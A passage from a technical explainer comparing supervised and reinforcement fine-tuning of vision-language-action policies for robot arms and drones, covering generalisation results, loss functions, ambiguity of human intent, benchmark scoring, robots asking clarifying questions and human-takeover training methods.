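| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% | | |
| Vision (5 tests) | 64.2% | 76.6% | 82% | 82% |
| Meaning (7 tests) | 54.0% | 72.8% | 69% | 78% |
| Execution (3 tests) | 39.8% | 78.3% | 51% | 83% |

Liu and colleagues describe SFT and PPO as comparable in vision, and the two did keep similar shares of their original success rates on the visual tests. PPO was still 12 percentage points ahead on those tests, compared with 16 points without the visual changes. PPO had a moderate advantage on the semantic tests. With unseen objects, for example, it succeeded in 71.4% of attempts and SFT in 45.3%.

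Most of the difference between SFT and PPO was in execution. When the arm started from an unfamiliar pose, SFT succeeded in 33.9% of attempts and PPO in 79.7%. When the simulator moved the object to a new place partway through the attempt, SFT succeeded in 28.6% and PPO in 74.5%.

### What the imitation policy does after a missed grasp

Videos of the attempts suggest why the gap in execution is so wide. In several, the SFT policy closes the gripper on nothing and moves to the plate as if it were holding the object. In others, it grasps the object and stops, or keeps trying to grasp something it already holds. The PPO policy often goes back and tries again.

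The planner's demonstrations explain much of this. The planner has the object's exact position and seldom needs a second attempt, so the data would contain few images of an empty gripper above an object and few actions that correct the mistake. OpenVLA also receives only the current image, with no record of its previous actions. It has to detect the empty gripper from that image alone, and the loss did little to train it to do so.

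The planner's recordings also contained pauses, and policies trained on them often got stuck. Liu and colleagues greatly reduced this problem by removing the actions in which the arm barely moved, about a third of the total. The improvement also shows how closely the SFT policy's faults reflected the way one particular planner moved the arm.

Repeated misses also occur on real robots. *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026) describes an imitation policy told to stack a blue teacup on a yellow one. It misses the blue cup, moves to the yellow one anyway, and then tries to pick up a purple one until time runs out. In the same test, the policy with reinforcement fine-tuning picks up the right cup and stacks it. In one of that policy's own failed attempts, an eraser slips out of its grip and lands on a pen, and the policy doesn't recover.

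Liu and colleagues also ran a small test on a real robot. They retrained both policies in a simulator set up to match a different arm, then used them on the real arm without further training, with six new objects. In 30 trials each, SFT grasped the object in 10% and PPO in 43%. PPO completed the whole task in about a quarter of its trials, again more than SFT. The SFT policy tended to overshoot, while the PPO policy moved jerkily but adjusted its position until it had a grip. PPO's success rate is still far too low for practical use, and Liu and colleagues call the test preliminary.

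### Is the loss to blame, or the data?

In this experiment, PPO and SFT use different training signals. They also learn from different situations, because PPO collects its own training data. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences, though many people read it as a verdict on SFT.

In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues consider whether PPO did better simply because it had more data. This seems unlikely, since the 64,000 demonstrations contain about 1.26 million steps and PPO overtook the best SFT policy on unseen objects and tables after about 0.4 million. They also suggest that PPO explored more widely. Its attempts covered more of the workspace and more gripper orientations, while the SFT policy's attempts stayed close to the planner's paths. If that is the reason, a better set of demonstrations might close much of the gap. A person operating the arm would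 miss some grasps and recover, and an engineer could also start some recordings with the gripper empty and in the wrong place.

The plateau at 16,000 demonstrations has a similar explanation. With 16 objects and 16 tables there are 256 pairs, so 16,000 demonstrations provide about 62 for each pair. The real-robot study of data scaling recommended about 50 demonstrations for each environment and object, because further repetition added little. Going from 16,000 to 64,000 quadrupled the repetition and added no new objects or tables. The two numbers may be similar by coincidence, since the experiments were so different, but one would expect a plateau when a dataset grows only by repetition.

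It isn't universal, either. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) trained π0.5 by behaviour cloning on a simulated chess task and tested each version in 1,000 trials:

| Demonstrations | Success |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.9% |
| 316 | 22.0% |
| 1,000 | 31.7% |
| 3,200 | 39.7% |
| 10,000 | 60.2% |

The last increase in data, to 10,000 demonstrations, improved success more than any earlier increase, and training for longer on the same demonstrations brought success to 64.1%. These datasets are smaller than the size at which OpenVLA levelled off, so success might still level off with more data. π0, trained with its standard recipe on the same 10,000 demonstrations, reached 77.7%. A ceiling found with one model and one recipe is therefore weak evidence of a limit on supervised fine-tuning in general.

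Reinforcement fine-tuning in familiar scenes doesn't necessarily prepare a policy for unfamiliar ones. *LIBERO-Plus* tested OpenVLA-OFT and RIPT-VLA, which adds reinforcement fine-tuning on the ordinary LIBERO tasks to OpenVLA-OFT. RIPT-VLA succeeded in 36.7% of attempts from new starting poses and 58.3% with a moved camera, compared with 37.2% and 59.7% for OpenVLA-OFT. The two policies differed by no more than three points on any of the seven scores.

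Broader practice seems to help. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a policy trained on simulated demonstrations succeeded in 5.6% of attempts on real robots. Reinforcement fine-tuning in the same plain simulator raised this to 33.4%, and randomising the scenes during practice raised it to 42.8%. The first gain came without any deliberate variety, which suggests that the range of scenes doesn't explain all of the improvement. But even in a fixed scene, a policy that practises gets into positions that no demonstration included.

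The size of the gain also depends on the task. Liu and colleagues repeated their comparison with an arm that had to open doors on appliances and furniture. In training conditions, SFT succeeded in 74.5% of attempts and PPO in 72.4%. In new conditions, PPO was ahead by about ten points on the execution tests and one point on the meaning tests, but behind by about five on the vision tests. With unfamiliar appliances, SFT succeeded in only 4.2% of attempts and PPO in only 15.1%. In *RLinf-VLA* (2025), an SFT policy and one with further reinforcement fine-tuning each closed a real drawer in 8 of 10 attempts. The SFT policy did it less directly because it had copied the human operator's habit of turning the gripper before pushing.

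Real demonstrations make a large difference as well. *WCM* (2026) tested versions of π0.5 in three sets of 25 attempts to pick up real objects:

| Training | Successes in each set of 25 | Total of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on simulated data | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| The same, then reinforcement fine-tuning in simulation | 7, 7, 6 | 20 |
| SFT on real data | 13, 2, 4 | 19 |
| The same, then reinforcement fine-tuning in simulation | 11, 8, 9 | 28 |

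Fifty real demonstrations did about as well overall as thousands of simulated ones followed by reinforcement fine-tuning. Comparing only the first two rows would overstate the failure of imitation, because much of that failure came from imitating in a simulator. The SFT policy trained on real data did far better in one set of trials than in the other two. Practice in simulation made the results more even across the sets, with a small loss in that one. These totals are small, so the exact differences are uncertain.

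A more direct test would keep the situations the same and change only the training signal. Engineers could train a fresh copy of OpenVLA with the SFT loss on the finished PPO policy's successful attempts, including its recoveries. If the copy generalised as well as PPO did, the planner's data would explain SFT's poorer generalisation. The chess study includes a much weaker version of this test, in which the policy made 1,000 attempts and then trained on its own successes as well as the demonstrations. Success rose from 29.9% to 32.9%, which could be due to chance. However, the policy usually failed, so its attempts may have contained few good recoveries.

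### Does imitation memorise?

The broader claim that supervised training memorises comes from research on language models and vision-language models. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used a card game in which the model has to make 24 from the numbers on four cards. The jack, queen and king all counted as ten in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement fine-tuning improved performance under the new rule, while SFT made it worse. They found a similar pattern in a navigation task when the form of the directions changed. They also found that reinforcement fine-tuning needed some SFT first, because without it the model didn't produce answers in a format the scoring program could use.

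Feng and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the gap in vision-language models to which examples each method trains on. For example, in a common form of reinforcement fine-tuning, the model makes several attempts at the same problem and learns from how each compares with the average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, none differs from the average, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. The method therefore concentrates on problems the model can sometimes solve, whereas SFT trains on every example, including those so hard that the model can only copy the answer.

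If this is the main cause, an engineer could select examples of suitable difficulty for SFT and gain much of the benefit without a reward. The loss function would then matter less than Chu, Zhai and colleagues' title suggests, though their result would still hold when people apply the two methods in the usual way.

Neither account transfers directly to robots. A robot's wrong movement changes what its camera sees next, whereas a wrong step in the card game spoils one answer. Robot demonstrations can also come from a motion planner, unlike a language model's training text. "Memorises" also poorly describes what Liu and colleagues measured. Their SFT policy kept as much of its success as PPO under new tables, textures and noise, which a policy that had only memorised images could not have done. It had trouble mainly when the required movements differed from those in its recordings.

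### What fine-tuning on actions erases

Engineers build policies on image-and-text models partly because these models have already learned about many objects that no robot has handled. That knowledge can fade during fine-tuning. The SFT loss scores only the predicted action, so it doesn't penalise weight changes that make the network worse at recognising rare objects or interpreting unusual sentences, unless a demonstration depends on those abilities.

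Fang, Zhang and colleagues found in their INT-ACT tests that, before any robot training, PaliGemma, the image-and-text model inside π0, could answer simple questions about the test instructions and objects with considerable understanding. The finished policies were less capable. Adding a negation about an irrelevant object to a command cut the fine-tuned π0's success rate from 46.5% to 22.2%. Training on reworded instructions raised the score for negated commands to 33.0%, still 22 points below the same policy's score on ordinary commands.

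The policies had even more trouble when a command required common sense and the table also held a distracting object. They usually succeeded when the command described a carrot as a rabbit's favourite vegetable, or when a toy rabbit was on the table, but when the two were combined, the fine-tuned π0 often disturbed the wrong object. All the policies frequently made this mistake when an orange was next to the orange juice.

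The robot doesn't get the full benefit of the pretraining, but these results don't prove that the pretrained knowledge is gone. The probing experiments on changed instructions found that a network can encode a word accurately without the word controlling the action. Answering a question about a picture is also easier than acting on the answer.

Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace some of the damage to the action expert, the untrained action module that Xu and colleagues also blame. Its early corrections to the pretrained network are almost meaningless, but they still change the network's weights. In one example, a robot told to put a spoon in a bin picks up a piece of rubbish instead.

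The obvious remedy is to freeze the pretrained network and train only the new module. When Driess and colleagues tried this, the success rate was 0%. The pretrained network has never had to represent the details that control a gripper, and the new module can't recover them from features that leave them out. Their own method has three parts:

1. The pretrained network learns to predict actions as tokens, in the same way it predicts words. This teaches it about robots without involving the new module.
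2. It also continues to train on image-and-text data and robot planning data, so that the loss rises if it forgets them. This is called co-training.
3. The action expert learns continuous movements from the pretrained network's internal features, but its corrections stop there and don't reach the pretrained weights. Driess and colleagues call this knowledge insulation.

If θ stands for the weights of the pretrained network, φ for those of the action expert, and h for the features that pass from one to the other, the combined loss is

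$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{tokens}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}\big(\phi;\ \mathrm{sg}[h_\theta]\big)$$

where α sets the balance between the two terms. The symbol sg means "stop gradient": the computer treats the features as fixed numbers when it works out how to change the weights. In use, the robot needs only the action expert's output, so it avoids the delay of producing action tokens one at a time. A version of π0 that uses tokens takes about three quarters of a second to plan one second of movement.

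Driess and colleagues report that the method restores much of the ability to follow instructions and speeds up training. It still uses only demonstrations and supervised losses, so the usual training recipe, rather than imitation itself, caused at least part of the loss of knowledge.

INT-ACT provides mixed evidence on co-training alone. Magma, which trained on robot data and image-and-text data together, lost only 2.1 points of success when the commands used different verbs, while the other VLAs lost 9 to 12. However, Magma completed only 29.2% of the original tasks, so its success rate had less room to fall. Negated commands cut its success roughly in half, from 27.7% to 14.2%.

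Pretraining on data from other robots doesn't always help a policy handle new conditions. In INT-ACT, a π0 model trained on a single robot dataset directly after image-and-text pretraining did better than one that had first trained on a large mixture of data from different robots. In the chess study, leaving out robot pretraining lowered success by less than one point, though the 10,000 demonstrations of one task may have made the earlier data unnecessary.

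### Imitation in unfamiliar homes

The best evidence that imitation does not generally fail in new conditions comes from robots in real buildings. The policy π0.5 (2025) was trained on about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled, two-armed robots doing chores in about 100 homes. Its training also included data from other robots, image-and-text data from the internet, and descriptions of the steps in each chore. Robots running the policy then cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. In a comparison that varied the number of training homes, the policy trained on all of them did about as well as one whose training had included the test homes.

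Like the method of Driess and colleagues, the π0.5 recipe trains on action tokens first and adds the action expert later. It uses no reinforcement fine-tuning. The single-task policies in the data-scaling study and Xiaomi's multi-task policy also succeeded in most of their attempts in unfamiliar places.

These results are compatible with the poor scores in simulation. LIBERO's demonstrations show the arm starting from nearly the same pose under the same camera, so a policy trained on them has no examples of how to adjust its movements when the starting pose or camera changes. A policy trained in a hundred kitchens has met many counter heights, cupboard handles and angles of approach, so most of the ways a new kitchen can differ are ones it has already seen vary. Both cases are called "out-of-distribution", but Chen and colleagues' claim that SFT "cannot generalize" to such conditions is wrong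 about the new kitchen.

The approach works only for variation that is practical to record. A well-funded company can record a hundred kitchens. An equivalent dataset for the drone would need flights past many kinds of post, from many starting points and in different winds, including flights in which the pilot drifts too close and corrects. The successes in homes also involve familiar chores with a fairly clear end state, such as a dish in a sink, and the scores mainly reflect whether the robot reached it. A robot can therefore score well in an unfamiliar kitchen while handling the dishes more roughly than their owner would like.

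## Why demonstrations do not settle what a person wants

The owner of those dishes wants them in one piece, but few people would think to say so aloud. For the flight between the posts, the five layers of the owner's intent might look like this:

| Layer | What it covers | In the flight between the posts |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | How things should be at the end | The drone is beyond the second post |
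| Route | The path to get there | Left of the first post, right of the second |
| Manner | How to move along the path | Slowly near the person, without jerks |
| Limits | What must not happen on any flight | Coming within two metres of anyone |
| Unstated expectations | What the person takes for granted | Staying out of the neighbour's garden |

The layers overlap. Flying slowly past a person is a matter of manner if the owner wants smooth video, but a limit if the person could get hurt. Unstated expectations can concern any of the other four layers.

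An instruction is only evidence of what a person wants, and it can mislead. Someone who faces the drone and says "pass on the left" may mean their own left. Task success can also differ from what the person wants, because it depends on a condition that a tester wrote. If that condition covers only the goal and the route, a drone succeeds even if it races past the person, and fails if it halts because a child has run between the posts, although its owner would be glad that it stopped.

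### One flight fits many aims

Suppose a pilot passes a post on the left while a person stands on the right. The pilot may have wanted to keep clear of the person, wanted a better view, or gone left out of habit. The recording could be identical in all three cases, and the label doesn't distinguish them because UAV-Flow's annotators described the movement but not the reason for it.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out a reward from observed behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) points out that many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward explains a flight if no other flight would have scored higher. A reward of zero for everything therefore explains any flight, because every flight ties. A reward for clearance or a reward for a good view may also explain the flight, and if one does, so does any positive multiple of it. Ng and Russell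 needed further criteria to choose among the candidates, such as preferring rewards under which the demonstrated behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

Their approach assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally, which people often don't. Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), drop this assumption and treat behaviour as the product of two unknowns, a reward R and a planner p that turns the reward into a policy π:

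$$p(R)=\pi$$

Suppose a pilot who always chooses the best action under a reward function R produces the policy π. A pilot who always chooses the worst action under −R produces the same policy, and so does a pilot who follows a fixed set of habits and wants nothing. These three pilots would act identically in every situation, so we could not tell them apart from any number of recordings. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem, because the absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one.

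This result concerns inference from behaviour alone, which people rarely have to rely on. Anyone watching the pilot assumes that pilots would rather not hit people and that they sometimes make mistakes. These assumptions rule out a pilot who always chooses the worst action. With such assumptions, varied demonstrations can greatly narrow down what the pilot might want.

Suppose an engineer starts out thinking that clearance, view and habit are equally likely reasons, and that a pilot acts on their reason 90% of the time. The first flight doesn't change these odds, because all three reasons predict a pass on the left. In a second yard the person stands on the left, the better view is still from the left, and the pilot passes on the right. The probability that the pilot cares about clearance becomes

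$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.1+0.1}\approx 0.82$$

and another flight of the same kind raises it to about 98%. But the calculation compares only the reasons on the engineer's list. If every bystander in the recordings wore an orange vest, "avoid people" and "avoid orange vests" would explain the flights equally well.

Behaviour cloning doesn't infer a reward, so it avoids part of this problem. If a policy did what the pilot would do in every situation, nobody would need to know the pilot's reasons. The reasons matter when the drone meets a situation the recordings don't cover, such as a bystander without a vest. A policy that has learned to avoid people and one that has learned to avoid vests may have the same loss on every recorded flight, and the SFT formula has no term that favours the first.

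### Errors that the loss treats as equal

SFT also gives no extra weight to the moments that matter most, even when the pilots demonstrated them correctly. An earlier example showed this for the logarithmic loss, and it is also true of squared error. Squared error penalises one large mistake more than several small ones that add up to the same amount, but the penalty does not depend on where the mistake happens.

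Suppose a flight has 100 steps, five of them near a person. A policy that flies 2 m/s too fast in those five steps and matches the pilot exactly in the rest has a mean squared speed error of 5 × 2² / 100 = 0.2. A policy whose speed is off by 0.45 m/s at every step has the same error, although that deviation would usually be harmless. The table also includes a policy that matches the pilot exactly near the person and less closely elsewhere.

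| Policy | Error near the person | Error elsewhere | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too fast near the person | 2 m/s | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Slightly off throughout | 0.45 m/s | 0.45 m/s | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Exact only near the person | 0 | 0.5 m/s | 0.24 | 0.48 |

The most careful policy has the highest squared error of the three. The absolute error used in L1 regression is an even worse guide, because it is far lower for the dangerous policy than for the other two.

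Better training would reduce all these errors, but as long as any remain, the loss counts an error near the person the same as an equally large error in open air. An engineer could change this by weighting the five steps near the person ten times as heavily, which would raise the weighted squared error of the dangerous policy to 1.38 and lower that of the careful one to 0.16. But someone would have to mark those steps first, because the recorded actions don't distinguish a pilot who slowed down for a person from one who slowed down for a turn.

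### Left, right or into the post

Squared error causes a different problem when pilots disagree, as in the earlier example where half of them swerve one metre left of a post (−1) and half one metre right (+1). If the policy outputs a sideways movement *a*, its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac12(a+1)^2+\tfrac12(a-1)^2=a^2+1$$

Squared error is lowest at *a* = 0, so the policy that minimises it flies straight at the post. Under L1 regression, the collision scores no better than passing on either side. If 70% of the pilots go left, L1 regression produces the left-hand route, whereas squared error produces the average, 40 centimetres left of the post's centre, where a drone of ordinary width might still clip the post.

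Diffusion and flow matching largely fix this by sampling one side or the other. Action tokens can do the same, because the bins for one metre left and one metre right each get a probability of about a half, and the bins between them get almost none.

The repair can be incomplete if a policy predicts several steps at once. FlowVLA, the drone policy that Yang and colleagues trained on UAV-Flow, predicts ten steps at a time, with separate probabilities for each step and each of the four action dimensions. If left and right were equally likely at every step and the policy sampled each step independently, the chance that all ten steps went the same way would be 1 in 512. In evaluation, the policy takes the most probable bin each time, which makes it less likely to mix left and right.

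None of these methods determines which side the person wants. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) trained a diffusion policy to put a square nut on a peg, using 60 demonstrations with the nut's handle facing left and 60 with it facing right. Both orientations are good ways to do the task, and the policy can produce either. If users wanted each orientation equally often and the policy chose at random, it would give them the one they wanted half the time, however well it had learned the distribution of demonstrations.

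More specific labels would help. If annotators had written "handle left" or "handle right", a policy that took instructions could learn two separate behaviours. The same approach would resolve the pilots' disagreement at the post. But labels can only separate differences that an annotator noticed and wrote down. For example, two pilots may fly at different distances from a person while both recordings carry the label "pass the post on the left".

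### How drone tests score the manoeuvre

Recent drone benchmarks measure more than the final position. Yang and colleagues give each simulated flight a completion score, with one part for carrying out the manoeuvre and one for the end state. If the task is to pass a specified object, the drone has to fly past it and then stop in the right place. A separate score measures how similar the drone's path is to one reference flight, with 1 meaning identical.

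One kind of score can rise while the other falls. The table compares FlowVLA's scores on four manoeuvres after imitation and after reinforcement fine-tuning with the completion score as the reward.

| Task | Success after imitation | Success after fine-tuning | Similarity after imitation | Similarity after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 55.0% | 90.8% | 0.394 | 0.335 |
| Rotate | 24.4% | 100% | 0.334 | 0.660 |
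| Land | 74.7% | 96.9% | 0.305 | 0.274 |
| Approach | 57.9% | 90.5% | 0.355 | 0.314 |
| All 273 test flights | 75.6% | 93.2% | 0.402 | 0.424 |

On three of the four tasks, the drone succeeded much more often but flew less like the reference. This may be fine, since there are many acceptable ways to pass the same object. But a high success rate is weak evidence that the drone still flies as the pilots did. If the pilots kept a comfortable distance though nobody required it, fine-tuning on the completion score could remove that habit without lowering the score.

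The similarity score doesn't measure manner well either. It uses dynamic time warping, which matches points on two paths even if the drones reached them at different times, so it takes little account of speed. It also represents the drone's heading by its cosine, which is the same for a quarter turn to the left or right. The completion score does check the direction of a turn. But none of UAV-Flow's eight kinds of manoeuvre is about speed, and the criteria Yang and colleagues describe concern positions, angles, distances and sides, so a drone that rushed past a bystander could do well on both scores.

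### Changing the words and checking the flight

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fly as Instructed*, tested more directly whether a drone's flight depends on what the instruction means. In simulation, they gave each policy 500 single instructions and counted a success only if the flight met every requirement on the path and the end state. They then used two sets of 500 pairs:

- In a contrastive pair, the two instructions have different meanings and the drone starts from the same place. Passing a tree on the left and passing it on the right would be such a pair.
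- In a paraphrase pair, the two instructions mean the same thing in different words.

A contrastive pair counts as a success only if both flights succeed, so a policy that ignores its instruction should fail any pair whose two flights are incompatible.

| Policy | Single instructions | Contrastive pairs | Paraphrase pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues' policy | 80.6% | 56.4% | 38.2% |
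| WorldVLN | 42.2% | 18.4% | 5.2% |
| Pi0-UAV | 33.2% | 20.8% | 9.2% |
| OpenVLA-UAV | 26.4% | 13.6% | 8.2% |

If the new policy's successes were independent, it would complete about 65% of pairs (0.806²). It completed 56.4% of the contrastive pairs, which is somewhat lower but far above the other policies. Its paraphrase score is more surprising. Both flights in a paraphrase pair are the same task, so a policy that understood the wording should usually succeed at both or fail at both, and its score should be close to 80.6%. The actual score was less than half that. Zhou and colleagues present the result as greater robustness to wording, which is true in comparison with the other three policies. But all four did worse on paraphrase pairs, where only the wording changed, than on contrastive pairs, where the meaning changed. The paraphrases may have been harder sentences than the originals,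 and the published scores can't rule that out.

The same study shows how much a test can miss if it checks only whether the policy reaches the goal. An earlier version of the policy, without two later additions, reached the goal in 54.5% of 521 test flights, but it completed the required steps in order in only 43.6% and reached the goal without touching anything in only 40.3%. It never stopped correctly on its own, because it had no way to determine that it had finished.

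One of the additions tracks which parts of the instruction the drone has completed. For each word that describes part of the task, a small network estimates the probability *m* that the drone has completed that part. The computer then adds a multiple of log(1 − *m*) to the word's attention score, which determines how strongly the word influences the next action. With a multiple of one and *m* = 0.9, the word's attention weight falls to about a tenth of its previous value before the computer rescales all the weights to add up to one. The drone stops when every part of the instruction is complete.

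On 170 flights with several steps, a network trained on labels that mark when each clause of an instruction is complete raised the share completed in order from 24.1% to 81.2%. This is ordinary supervised learning, but the labels contain information that is missing when a flight is paired only with its instruction. Someone had to record which part of the flight corresponded to "pass the first tree" and which to "pass the second".

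Zhou and colleagues also flew a real drone on six tasks, including passing a tree on the right and flying to the area behind a person. They recorded only one flight per task, so the flights show that the system can work outside a simulator but don't give a success rate.

### Short commands and the steps they leave out

People who operate drones often give much shorter commands than these tests use. *HUGE-Bench* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "inspect the building on the left". The drone has to identify the building, approach it, descend to a suitable height, circle it at a safe distance, and return to where it started. The command names only the first of these steps, so the drone must infer the other four. On average, each word of instruction in HUGE-Bench corresponds to 32 metres of flight, compared with less than four in UAV-Flow.

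The benchmark has eight kinds of task in simulated copies of four real places. Its main score, coverage, is the share of points on a reference path that the drone comes close to. A progress score measures how many of the task's stages the drone completes. Guo and colleagues trained and tested four policies with brief commands and again with step-by-step instructions:

| Policy | Coverage, step by step | Coverage, brief | Progress, step by step | Progress, brief |
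|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 14.7% | 11.2% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| FastVLM with π0's action module | 47.6% | 28.5% | 76.1% | 63.3% |
| π0 | 61.3% | 55.8% | 75.2% | 65.3% |
| π0.5 | 69.8% | 58.1% | 78.1% | 61.8% |

Every policy did worse with brief commands, even though it had been trained on such commands. π0.5 had learned a good deal from demonstrations about what "inspect" involves, but spelling out the steps still raised its coverage by 12 points.

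In some failures, π0 circled or landed at the wrong target. The flight was well formed and would have been correct for a different instruction. On long tasks, π0 lost track of its progress and stopped early or repeated part of the route. OpenVLA had the lowest collision rate in the benchmark, 0.3%, but it made little progress on the tasks and sometimes spun in place. A drone can stay within every limit by doing almost nothing, so a score for staying within limits means little without scores for reaching the goal and following the route.

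Guo and colleagues generated the reference flights with fixed rules for each task, so "inspect" always means a full circuit and a return to the start. SFT is well suited to learning this convention because every demonstration follows it. But a policy with a perfect score would still fly the full circuit for an owner who wanted only a look at a broken gutter. The benchmark tests whether a policy has learned what a command usually implies, but the person giving the command may mean something else this time.

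### When a robot should ask

A robot can sometimes resolve this by asking. *Robots That Ask For Help*, by Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), introduced an influential method called KnowNo. In their example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The method works as follows:

1. A language model lists four possible next steps. The computer adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
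2. The language model assigns a confidence to each option.
3. The computer keeps every option whose confidence is above a threshold.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks the person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence values into sets of options with a known error rate. Engineers collect a few hundred example situations and label the correct option in each. With 400 examples and a target of 85%, the basic version sets the threshold so that the correct option meets it in at least 341 of them. If that threshold is 0.2, and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.3, the robot keeps both options and asks. If the model is often confidently wrong, the threshold is lower and the robot asks more questions, but the 85% guarantee holds for new situations drawn from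 the same source as the examples.

In kitchen tests on a real robot, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of trials and chose a correct plan in 87%, compared with 62% for a version that never asked. When a robot arm had to sort food according to a person's partly unstated preferences, KnowNo met its target of 75% correct plans but asked at least once in 92% of trials. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the plan and that the person answers accurately. In the kitchen, the robot completed the task in only 76% of trials.

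Yuan and colleagues address the first of these assumptions by checking what the policy can actually do. Their system draws ten possible action sequences from the policy, uses a learned simulator to predict the outcome of each, and has an image-and-text model describe the outcomes in words. The same kind of model then chooses among them, with "none of the above" as an extra option. To make it less overconfident, Yuan and colleagues first have it list what the person might want. If *y* is an option, *L* the instruction, *ℓ* the descriptions of the outcomes and *θ* a possible intent, the probability of the option is

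$$P(y\mid \ell, L)=\sum_{\theta}P(y\mid \ell,\theta)\,P(\theta\mid L)$$

Suppose someone tells a drone to "pass the post on my good side", and all ten candidate sequences pass on the left. A model that compares only these sequences would probably choose left. If it first accounts for the person being equally likely to mean left or right, and each intent fits its matching option with probability 0.95, then "pass on the left" and "none of the above" each get a probability of 0.5, so the drone should ask which side the person means. If the answer is "right", none of the sequences is suitable, and the system asks a person to help with the flying instead of choosing the nearest match.

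In the team's experiments, a real arm put a cup into one of two bins. People had to control the robot for 6% of the time on average with the new system, 10% when they stepped in whenever they saw fit, and 16% when the robot requested help because several copies of its policy disagreed. The comparison somewhat favors the new system, because it counts a whole question and answer as a single step of human effort.

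These systems place a separate model above the policy. *Ask-to-Clarify* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead trained the robot's own network to ask questions. The training used 1,150 synthetic dialogues to teach the network to recognise ambiguous requests and ask about them, then 410 demonstrations to teach it to act. On 11 real tasks with 20 trials each, the system succeeded in 82.7% of trials when it started from ambiguous instructions such as "put the fruit on the plate". π0 succeeded in 79.1% when it received clear instructions from the start. The difference is about eight trials out of 220, so asking reduced the robot's success rate little or not at all.

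However, when Lin and colleagues let the action training change the language part of the network, even partially, the robot stopped asking and failed every task. The SFT loss on actions did not preserve the ability to ask, just as it does not preserve pretrained knowledge. Lin and colleagues solved this by freezing the language part and training a small connecting module along with the part that produces movements. Without that module, freezing led to complete failure, as it did when Driess and colleagues froze their pretrained network.

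Newer work concentrates on when to ask and what to ask. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses complete rollouts to set the threshold for requesting help, so the threshold depends on whether the whole task succeeds and not on how uncertain one action is. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a robot that also estimates whether help would improve the result, given the operator's expertise. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) describes a method for finding questions that narrow the options quickly and are easy for people to answer.

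Most of the questions in these experiments concern the goal, such as which bowl, which bin or which colour of block. A drone could similarly ask "left or right?" before take-off. Manner, limits and unstated expectations are harder to cover. A model generates the list of options, and *CLARA* (2026) reports that image-and-text models tend to overestimate how well they have understood a vague command. If the list omits the neighbour's garden, the drone won't ask about it, and the person may not think to mention it. Answering eight questions before a ten-second flight could also take as much effort as flying the drone by hand, so the policy needs sensible defaults for most of what the instruction leaves open.

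## Corrections, comparisons and explanations from people

People often recognise bad behaviour that they wouldn't have thought to rule out in advance. Someone who sees a drone rush past a bystander can take over the controls, pick the better of two flights, or say what was wrong. Each reaction adds information that a successful demonstration lacks, but it also takes the person's time and can teach the policy something they didn't mean.

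### Taking over the controls

DAgger's experts have to steer a machine that doesn't reliably respond, which can make them overcorrect. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, therefore let the person take full control. Their method, human-gated DAgger, works as follows:

1. The policy drives while a person watches.
2. When the person judges the situation unsafe, they take full control and steer back to a safe one.
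3. A computer adds the person's actions to the dataset, but only those from the takeover.
4. The person hands control back, and the policy continues.
5. After several attempts, engineers retrain the policy on the old and new data together.

Kelly and colleagues tested training on human takeovers by having policies drive between parked cars on a two-lane road. Every method started with 10,000 recorded actions and added at most 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the rate of leaving the road or hitting a car fell faster and more steadily for policies trained on takeovers than for policies trained on the same number of ordinary demonstration actions.

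As in DAgger, the person shows what to do in the situations where this particular policy gets into trouble. But someone has to watch every attempt and react in time, and Kelly and colleagues say the method is unsuitable where people can't quickly spot danger. A drone flying at 2 m/s covers 1.4 metres during a reaction time of 0.7 seconds. To keep it two metres from a bystander, the pilot has to decide to take over when it is still 3.4 metres away, perhaps just before the policy would have slowed down by itself. Some takeovers will therefore be unnecessary, and a policy trained on them may become too timid.

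### Going back before trying again

*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) changed what people do after they take over from a robot's policy. Operators steer the robot's gripper by moving a virtual-reality controller while pressing its side button, and the policy resumes when they release it. The system uses only movement relative to where the hand was when the operator pressed the button, so operators don't have to line up with the robot first.

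Operators follow two rules. The first is to bring the robot back to a situation familiar from the demonstrations and then complete the current step of the task. The second is to end the attempt after that step, because later steps would otherwise start from situations the operator had partly created.

The training data consists of the original demonstrations, the parts of each attempt that a person controlled, and whole attempts that the policy completed without help. Hu and colleagues exclude the policy's own actions in all other attempts because those actions include the mistakes. The flow-matching loss is unchanged.

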